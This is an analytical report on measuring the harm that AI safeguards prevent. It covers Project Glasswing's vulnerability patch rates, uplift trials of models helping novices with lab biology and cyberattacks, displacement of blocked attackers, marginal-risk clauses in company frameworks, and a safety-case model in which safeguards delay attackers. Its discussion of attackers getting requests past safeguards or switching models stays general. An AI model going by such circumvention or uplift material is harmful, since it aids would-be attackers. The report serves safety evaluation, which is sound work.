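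Finding a flaw prevents harm only if someone repairs it. Of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by May, maintainers had repaired 75, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, checked the public ledger after nearly five months. Anthropic's total had reached 26,153 findings, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

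Those figures leave out repairs that companies made to their own products, which tend to be much faster. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

It is also unclear how much the new model itself contributed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws (90% interval 3 to 13 months), but that its advantage in finding them is uncertain. At 21 large organisations, serious flaws rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic alone, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already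 scanned. Project Glasswing may therefore have achieved much more than no search would have, but perhaps only a little more than an equally expensive search with older models.

### Four questions about a repaired flaw

The harm prevented by fixing a flaw depends on whether an attacker would have found it first, whether the attacker would have used it, how many systems were exposed, and how much damage each break-in would have done.

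Two studies from 2017 help estimate the chance that an attacker will find a flaw that someone else has already found. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), from the research organisation RAND, examined a private collection of secret flaws and the tools built to exploit them. The chance that someone else would independently discover a given flaw was 5.7% within a year and less than 1% within the first 90 days, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, which warns that the collection was small and perhaps unusual. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers and found that more than one party had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android phones.

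Time explains part of the gap. At 5.7% a year, the chance of rediscovery would reach 25% after five years, so the harm averted depends on how long the flaw would otherwise have gone unrepaired. Neither study directly counted discoveries by attackers, who don't report them.

AI has probably raised the rate at which different people find the same security flaw. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, are now reported more than once. Linus Torvalds, who created the core of the Linux operating system, has also complained about duplicates. He wrote, in a note quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, that anyone who finds a bug with AI tools should assume somebody else has found it too.

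A higher rate of rediscovery can raise or lower the harm averted, depending on who else would find the flaw. Repairing a flaw prevents more harm if attackers are more likely to find it. But the first finder deserves less credit if other well-meaning researchers are more likely to find it, because they would soon have reported it anyway. Garrity counted 18 Glasswing findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so those reports prevented no harm.

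Most flaws never get used. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity found that the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number published in that period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Of 1,061 published flaws that researchers had found with AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. They had used only one of the 126 published flaws from Glasswing.

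AI has therefore not clearly raised the share of flaws that attackers exploit. The share fell because published flaws grew by 45% in six months while newly exploited ones grew by 10%. But it may be too early to tell, because attackers often start using a flaw months after its publication. Attackers also seem to be exploiting flaws sooner. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly published serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

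The 1.4% is a poor guide to how often attackers would have exploited flaws that nobody repaired. It covers flaws that became public, usually with a repair available, and excludes attacks that nobody noticed. An attacker who finds a secret flaw was often looking for one to use, so the share exploited could be much higher.

There is little evidence on exposure. One flaw in the Glasswing reports was in wolfSSL, security software that runs on billions of devices, but attackers would never have broken into more than a small fraction of them. Other flaws are in code that no outsider can reach. Repairs also protect only the systems that install them. Bagnall contrasts workstations that update themselves with large server systems, where planning upgrades seems to be a full-time job for some engineers.

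The size of the loss is usually a guess too. The $170,000 median is for data breaches, and a flaw that let someone shut down a hospital could cost far more. Glasswing produced one case with a definite amount, although it did not involve a software flaw. Anthropic reports that the model helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account. This is a gross figure, because the bank's other checks might have caught the transfer, or the bank might have recovered some of the money.

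### An illustrative calculation from 1,000 repairs

The next table applies all four questions in turn to 1,000 repaired flaws. The chances of discovery come from Ablon and Bogart, Herr and colleagues, and Bagnall's estimate for Samba. The lowest share exploited is Garrity's 1.4%, and the loss is the $170,000 median. All other inputs are invented.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attacker finds the flaw before anyone else repairs it | 5.7% | 12.7% | One third |
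| Flaws that attackers find | 57 | 127 | 333 |
| Share of those that they exploit | 1.4% | 5% | 20% |
| Flaws exploited | 0.8 | 6.4 | 67 |
| Systems broken into per exploited flaw | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Break-ins averted | 8 | 318 | 13,300 |
| Loss averted at $170,000 each | $1.4 million | $54 million | $2.3 billion |

The highest result is more than 1,600 times the lowest, although none of the inputs is absurd. A company that assumed attackers would exploit all 1,000 flaws, with 50 break-ins per flaw, would claim $8.5 billion, about 157 times the middle result.

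The terms are probably correlated, which would raise the total. Attackers search hardest in popular software, so the flaws they would have found tend to expose the most systems. But an attacker who can no longer use one flaw may switch to another, which a later section examines.

Publishing a flaw can also cause harm. At the rate Garrity found for AI-discovered flaws, attackers would exploit about 13 of the 1,000 anyway. Of all the flaws exploited in early 2026, 77% had no known exploitation until after publication, and the same share of the 13 would be about ten. Bagnall warns that AI makes it easier to work out an attack from a repair or an announcement. If attackers would never have found those ten flaws on their own, publishing the 1,000 would expose more flaws to attack than it protected in both the low and middle columns. Each of the ten would probably affect fewer systems, because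 many owners would have installed the repair by then. A fair estimate would subtract the resulting break-ins as part of C, the harm the safeguard itself causes, and would require data on how quickly people install updates.

Better AI for attackers would make the defenders' figures look better, just as a more dangerous chatbot raised the number of frauds prevented in the first section. Uren (2026) reported in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June 2026 that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. If AI raised the chance of attackers finding a flaw from 12.7% to one third and nothing else changed, the middle estimate would grow from $54 million to about $142 million, even though every unrepaired flaw would have become more dangerous.

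## Trials of what an unprotected model adds for a would-be attacker

No biological attack is known to have been made possible by a chatbot, so researchers cannot count such attacks. Instead, they run trials to find out how much a model would help an attacker if it did not refuse. A refusal prevents harm only if the answer would have made the person more likely to cause harm than other sources would.

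The trials therefore compare the chance of success of people who have an unprotected model, p₁, with that of people who have only the internet, p₀. In the accounting formula from the first section, s is p₁, and attackers who would succeed with the internet alone count as displaced, so s × (1 − m) equals p₁ − p₀. If 3% of attackers would succeed with the model and 2% without it, refusals can prevent only one of the three successes per 100 attackers.

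Even that is an upper limit, because someone the chatbot refuses can still ask it innocent-looking questions or turn to another model, which the next section discusses.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

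For eight weeks in mid-2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day. Their tasks resembled the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used only harmless materials. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. The table combines the paper's ratios with success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* A ratio above one favours the group with models.

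| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Core: growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Core: assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Core: producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
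| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Four people with models and five without completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The differences on individual tasks were not statistically significant either, although the one for growing cells came close.

The models may have helped people get started. Participants who had them grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with models grew cells successfully, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But attendance could have depended on how well the work was going, so this comparison is less reliable than one that includes everybody. It was also one of many comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for that.

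Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A few people who got a long way would therefore put their group ahead on many steps at once.

### What nine successes can show

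There were only nine successes in total, so one or two people could have reversed the main result. If two more participants with models had finished, their group's success rate would have been 7.8%, compared with 6.6% for the other group. The 95% interval for the difference ranges from 99 fewer successes per 1,000 novices with models to 69 more.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. They had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group would finish, and outside forecasters were also too optimistic. If models really raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, which doubles the odds, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only 36% of the time. If they raised it to about 17%, the trial would find one 73% of the time. By the formula given earlier for trial size, detecting a doubling of the success rate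 from 6.6% would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as took part.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimates that AI multiplied the chance of completing the three core tasks by 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a typical task of this kind, the estimate is 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helped at all. The first estimate is above one, although fewer people with AI finished the core tasks, because the statistical model also uses results from the tasks at which they did better. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, and it assumes that the effects on different tasks are related. It is still good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not make novices like these five times as likely to succeed, though they could have made no difference or doubled the chance.

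### Why written plans and laboratory work differ

Trials of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology questions and coding problems. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, and multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models beat experts on some tests. The exception was a set of long virology tasks, which showed no clear difference between the scores of novices with models (0.53) and those without (0.58).

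Anthropic has tested how well people can plan virology work on paper. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the company's April 2026 safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, gives average scores from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of the model. But people with the model's help averaged 4.3 critical failures, so a plan could score much higher than the control group's and still not work.

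Part of the gap between plans and laboratory work comes from this kind of scoring. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and a person has a 90% chance of getting each one right. A written plan would earn about 90% of the points. In the laboratory, where one failed step can ruin the result, the person would succeed only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Someone answering a written question can also copy the model's answer, while someone in a laboratory has to carry it out. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words.

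Biologists call such practical know-how tacit knowledge, and many of them took the trial as evidence that it protects the public from untrained attackers. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis from the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, found another reason for the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to see where the DNA task had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the right ones. But many of those 56 had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones.

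| Stage of the DNA task, group with models | People |
|---|---|
| Took part in the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people who had a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the 56 who had seemed to have one. Choosing the materials and the method needs no manual skill, and the models often gave wrong advice about it. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, the whole group's success rate would have been 32% instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose badly may also have been worse at lab work. Most of the group would still have failed the core sequence, since only 18% produced the harmless virus.

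The analysis matters for safeguards because refusing to give wrong advice prevents no harm and might even help an attacker who would otherwise have wasted weeks on the wrong materials.

### Were these the right people?

One common objection is that novices are the wrong group to test, because a trained biologist is much more likely to carry out an attack successfully. Suppose a model doubles everyone's chance of success. If there are 1,000 untrained attackers, each one's chance rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, which adds 0.1 expected successful attacks. If there are also ten trained biologists, each one's chance rises from 5% to 10%, which adds 0.5. A trial that tested only novices could therefore measure the doubling correctly but miss most of the added harm.

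A model may help experts either more or less than novices, because experts have less to learn from it but are better at noticing its mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while other users carried the errors into their plans.

A trial in computer security gives weak evidence in the other direction. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, asked 157 people to carry out three complete attacks and gave a random half of them access to AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks with or without AI, and most of the differences were not significant.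 Half of those with AI had requests refused, so the trial may understate what an unprotected model would add.

Even a trial of novices can miss the rare person who uses a model exceptionally well. If one novice in 1,000 could do so, a group of 77 would have only a 7% chance of including one. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined attacker might learn to get much more out of the same model, and the average result for ordinary participants would not show this.

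Testing experts is harder. In an essay published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organisers points out that experts are hard to recruit and that success is hard to define when the work is new. Research on dangerous subjects also needs closer oversight. The organiser calls for pilot studies to begin now, which seems right, because results for novices are weak evidence about the people most likely to succeed.

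### Was eight weeks long enough?

Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, but a real attacker could spend years. Half of the people with models had grown cells by day 31, and half of the internet group had done so by day 45. With more time, the model group's head start might have led to more completed tasks, or the internet group might have caught up. A longer trial would probably also produce more successes, which would make the result more precise.

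Other features of the trial made the work harder or easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, but they had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to buy materials, and never had to join the separate tasks into one project. The METR essay concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

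Lack of experience may be a weaker barrier than the low completion rate suggests. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this claim, since 55% of the novices with only the internet learned to grow human cells, a skill people traditionally learn from a mentor. But fewer than 7% of those novices completed all three core tasks in the eight weeks, so inexperience did stop most of them.

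### Results that expire with the model

The models in the Active Site trial are well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly worded questions better. This suggests a repeat trial could find a larger effect, although better advice would not supply the manual skill.

Written plans have already improved from one model to the next. In Anthropic's trial, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6. By September 2026 the company was treating Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, which it describes as a cautious judgement, not an established fact. Biologists who tested the model rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4,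 but there was no internet-only group for comparison.

The harm a safeguard can prevent therefore depends on the model it protects. Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers ask a chatbot for help, and one of them would succeed with the internet alone. The first three rows of the table use the Active Site estimate for the core tasks and its 95% interval, as if they applied to a whole attack. The last row is for a hypothetical later model.

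| Effect of the unprotected model on the chance of success | Expected attacks with it | Most that refusals could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| × 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.31 |
| × 1.32 | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| × 2.35 | 2.35 | 1.35 |
| × 5 | 5 | 4 |

In the first row, refusals would do harm because they would keep bad advice from attackers. A company that measured 0.32 on the old model and kept quoting that figure for the later one would understate the possible benefit by a factor of more than 12, even if the filter and the number of blocked requests stayed the same.

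Trials can hardly keep up with the release of new models. According to METR, companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for the models released in between. Anthropic already skips uplift trials for some models that it does not expect to change its assessment of the risk. Skipping them is a reasonable way to save effort, but any estimate of what the safeguards on those models prevent then has to rely on a trial of a different model.

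## Where blocked attackers go next

The trials in the last section compared people who had an unprotected model with people who had only the internet. But when one chatbot refuses to help, an attacker can often try another. Criminologists call this displacement, meaning that prevention moves a crime instead of stopping it. In the accounting formula, it is m, the share of blocked harm that happens elsewhere.

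Blocked attackers can change their tool, target, time or method. A scammer who loses an account with one company may open one with a rival. A phisher who can't fool a large bank's customers may try a small bank's customers, and a hacker may wait six months for a better model. When Claude refused to name real people, the Russian operative in the Central African Republic changed his method and cited anonymous sources instead.

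Protection can also spread beyond what it was meant to cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. If thieves know that some banks in a city use a new fraud detector but not which ones, they may avoid all of them.

Because of displacement, a company can accurately report how many attempts it stopped while total harm stays the same. Suppose 600 fraudsters each commit one fraud a month with an AI model's help. Company A adds a filter that stops 200 of its 300 fraudsters, and they all move to other models. A month later, company B has 280 fraudsters and adds a filter that stops 180 of them, who also move to other models.

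| Frauds per month using | Before | After A's filter | After B's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's chatbot | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Company B's chatbot | 200 | 280 | 100 |
| A downloaded model | 100 | 220 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The companies can truthfully report 380 stopped fraudsters between them, although up to 80 of these may be people both companies stopped. If one in five had given up instead of moving, the same 380 stops would have prevented 76 frauds a month.

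### How criminologists measure displacement

Criminologists usually compare three areas: the protected area, a buffer zone around it where displaced crime would most likely appear, and a distant control area that shows what would have happened anyway. The table gives invented numbers of burglaries before and after police install cameras. Burglaries in the control area fell by 10%, so the expected figures assume the same fall in the other two areas.

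| Area | Before | After | Expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cameras (A) | 200 | 120 | 180 | −60 |
| Buffer zone (B) | 300 | 290 | 270 | +20 |
| Control (C) | 1,000 | 900 | | |

Burglaries in the buffer zone fell, so a before-and-after comparison would not show the displacement. But there were still 20 more than expected, which suggests that a third of the 60 prevented burglaries moved next door and that the cameras prevented 40 overall. If the buffer zone had had 250 burglaries, 20 fewer than expected, protection would have spread there, and the cameras would have prevented 80 overall.

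The weighted displacement quotient expresses this as one number, where 0 means before and 1 means after:

quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The quotient here is (0.322 − 0.300)/(0.133 − 0.200), or about −0.33. When crime in the protected area has fallen relative to the control area, a negative quotient suggests displacement and a positive one suggests that protection spread. A quotient below −1 means that displacement has outweighed the benefit.

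Displacement, in which blocked offenders commit crimes elsewhere or in other ways, is less common than many people assume. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. It found displacement in 26% of the 574 observations in those evaluations, and in 27% it found a diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell beyond what the measures targeted. When crime did move, less of it tended to move than was prevented.

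The 26% is a share of observations, so it does not mean that 26% of the prevented crime moved. It also rests on a loose test. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. *Appendix A* recommends using the numbers only as a general guide. Evaluators can also miss displacement of a kind they didn't look for, such as a burglar who takes up card fraud.

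Reviews of other interventions reached similar conclusions. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, found that crime also fell in most of the areas surrounding targeted police work, although they could not test this result statistically. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, which covers 43 studies of interventions in larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

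These results may be too optimistic for chatbots. A burglar who moves to another neighbourhood has to learn which houses are empty and how to get away, but a banned chatbot user only has to open another website. Online crime is probably a better guide.

### Police action against attack-for-hire websites

Websites called booters let customers knock a person or website offline by flooding the connection with traffic. A month of attacks typically costs $10 to $20, and many victims seem to be people playing online games. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used decoy servers, through which booters unknowingly relayed traffic, to count attacks. They fitted an interrupted time series model to the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth in attacks and seasonal patterns.

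| Event | Fall in attacks (95% interval) | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum bans booter adverts, October 2016 | 30% (25 to 35) | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing in the case of the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% (15 to 32) | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police close the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% (12 to 30) | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% (34 to 46) | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
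| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% (27 to 37) | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The intervals are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients, and the last column is each fall multiplied by its duration. By this measure, the FBI operation prevented about 6% of a year's attacks. A press release that mentioned only the 32% fall would be accurate, but readers might assume it was permanent.

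The table probably makes police work look more reliable than it is. Collier and colleagues first looked for periods in which attacks dropped well below the trend, then matched them to events. The table therefore omits police actions that had no visible effect, such as the arrests of booter customers in December 2016.

The study found several kinds of displacement. After the FBI closed two of the three largest booters, the third ended up with about 60% of the market as it recovered. One of the closed booters reopened in March under a similar name. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), which examined the same operation, found that the total number of booter addresses kept rising despite the seizures. After the Webstresser closure, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who had led it.

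Booters also seem to have changed their method. From March 2019, the decoys recorded little growth, but the totals booters published on their own websites kept rising. Collier and colleagues believe that the booters had started sending traffic directly from hijacked computers, which the decoys can't detect. Researchers with only the decoy data would have mistaken this change for prevention.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) concludes that the earlier operations caused considerable declines, but that these were often short-lived because customers moved to other booters. The forum's ban on adverts also scattered the trade across private chat channels, so police had no central site to watch.

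Warnings may work better than closures. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts telling young people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. With attacks in both countries scaled to start at 100, the UK trend's slope fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 while the adverts ran, while the US slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. This suggests that the adverts stopped the growth in UK attacks. Unlike closures, adverts also give customers no reason to switch to another booter. Collier and colleagues call the reduction lasting, but UK attacks spiked in August and then started to grow again.

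### Attackers who change accounts or models

Some people who misuse AI are persistent, like a man in Bangladesh who had 29 Claude accounts. But such cases don't show what share of banned users come back or go elsewhere, and it is unclear whether anyone tracks this systematically.

A company may recognise a banned user who returns, but it can't normally see that person open an account with a rival. If the user switches to a downloaded model, there may be no record at any company, because the model can run on the user's own computer.

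Companies could learn much more by sharing data. Suppose company A gives its rivals coded versions of the payment details and device identifiers of 1,000 people it has banned for fraud. The rivals find 150 of them among the fraudsters they have caught. If the rivals catch half of their fraudsters, about 300 of the 1,000 are probably using their chatbots for fraud. The companies would still have to compare each person's activity before and after the ban, since someone who already used both chatbots may not have moved any fraud. They would also need to estimate the damage each person did, because m has to be weighted by damage.

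Even then, the estimate would leave out downloaded models. Sharing could also make wrongful bans more harmful. If other companies had copied the bans that Anthropic later reversed, innocent people could have lost access to every major chatbot.

### The dispute over marginal risk

Risk modellers use "marginal risk" for the danger that AI adds to a world without it. AI companies also use the term for the danger that one company's model adds to a world that already has other models. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success with the internet alone and a 5% chance with either of two equally capable chatbots. Adding refusals to only one chatbot leaves the attacker's chance at 5%, because the attacker can use the other.

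The safeguard still blocks legitimate users, and it can be expensive to run. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing power they need. A company that pays for protection while its rivals don't may fall behind them without making anyone safer.

One reply is that even a small obstacle stops some people. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. This shows that many customers won't change how they pay to keep using one service, but some of the other 89% may have found another booter that still took PayPal.

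Safeguards can also help by delaying attackers. Suppose hackers with an unprotected version of a leading model would break into ten companies a month, and an equally capable downloadable model appears six months later. The safeguards can prevent up to 60 break-ins before then. Some of these may only be postponed, if the hackers wait and then attack the same companies. But if defenders use the six months to repair half of the flaws the hackers would have used, the hackers will then break into five companies a month instead of ten, so the delay prevents another 60 break-ins over the following year.

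OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar case, describing the present as a "defender's window" in which to fix weaknesses before AI hacking abilities become widely available. The value of the delay depends on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the leading ones. The headline of Uren's 2026 article calls the debate over Mythos moot because of advances in open-weight models, which suggests that the lag may be too short to matter much.

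The marginal-risk argument also fails if every company acts on it. Suppose ten companies sell equally capable chatbots, and attackers are willing to try all ten. As long as two or more companies lack safeguards, each of them can correctly say that adding its own would prevent nothing. If all ten reason this way, every attacker gets help. Once nine have safeguards, the tenth company's decision determines whether attackers get help.

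Both sides can therefore be right at different times. A safeguard prevents little harm if attackers can switch to an unprotected system that is just as capable and easy to use. But a company has an obvious interest in believing that its rivals offer such systems.

### What the frameworks allow

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but several adjustments that each seemed too small to matter could add up to a large one. The clause may change, since OpenAI announced in August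 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

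Anthropic may use a marginal-risk argument to justify going ahead even when industry-wide risk is high. If it does, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major part, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the danger from other models. If it has clear evidence that it leads the field with a model able to automate AI research, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

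In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI worries that other companies will use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep.

Comparing models with a fixed baseline reveals danger that accumulates through small increases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* measures how much a model helps novices with biological and chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Suppose ten companies release models in turn, and each raises a novice's chance of success by half a percentage point over the previous model. Each company could call its own contribution small, but the tenth model would be five points above the 2021 baseline. However, this comparison does not show how much harm the tenth company's refusals would prevent while the ninth model remained available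 without safeguards.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also allows comparisons with other models, but as grounds for an exemption from the outside testing that companies signing the code normally need. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can claim the exemption if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code. A rival's unprotected model would not qualify for that comparison unless it had also been shown to comply.

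## Risk models and expert forecasts

None of the methods so far can show how many catastrophes a safeguard prevents, because they are too rare to count and too dangerous to allow in an experiment. To get a figure, researchers have to either calculate it from component quantities that they can measure or guess, or ask experts to estimate the risk directly.

### A model of attackers' time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) takes the first approach. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. This one models safeguards as delays, so an attacker who has to spend a day getting around them for each answer will make less progress before giving up. The model covers attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts an attempt only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it.

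| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Experts' judgement |
| D | Average damage per successful attempt | Experts' judgement |
| f(t) | How attackers differ in the time t they will invest | Experts' judgement |
| p₀(t) | Chance of success after time t with no AI assistant | Experts' judgement |
| p₁(t) | The same with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
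| Q | Dangerous requests an attacker makes per day to an unprotected assistant | Experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | Paid testers |

The expected yearly damage is R₀ with no assistant, R₁ with an unprotected one and R₂ with a protected one:

R₀ = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt

R₁ = a × D × ∫ p₁(t) f(t) dt

R₂ = a × D × ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt

Each integral is the average chance of success across all attackers, given how long each is willing to work. The only curve missing from the table of inputs is p₂, the chance of success with the protected assistant, which the model derives from p₁:

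p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

Making r requests to the unprotected assistant takes r/Q days. With the protected one, the attacker reaches the same point E(r) days later. Suppose the attacker makes two requests a day, and getting each one past the safeguards takes an extra day. In 30 days with the unprotected assistant, the attacker makes 60 requests, so the safeguards would add 60 days. The chance of success after 90 days with the protected assistant is therefore the same as after 30 days with the unprotected one. These figures and the others in the next table are invented.

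| Days invested | Share of attackers | No assistant | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 | 50% | 0.4% | 4% | 1% |
| 270 | 25% | 3.2% | 11% | 4% |
| Average | | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |

With 10 attempts a year and 100 units of damage per success (the units could be deaths or millions of dollars), R₀ is 10, R₁ is 50 and R₂ is 15.

The model outputs the uplift that remains with the safeguards in place, which is the damage the protected assistant adds compared with a world without it (R₂ − R₀ = 5). A company needs this figure to decide whether to release the assistant. To decide whether the safeguards are worth their cost, it needs the harm they prevent, which is R₁ − R₂ = 35.

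Uplift and harm prevented are easy to confuse, and a misprint in the paper makes them easier to confuse. The equation for R₀ contains p₁, the curve for the unprotected assistant, but under the paper's definitions, it should be p₀. Using the equation as printed would give an uplift of 15 − 50 = −35, which is the negative of the harm prevented.

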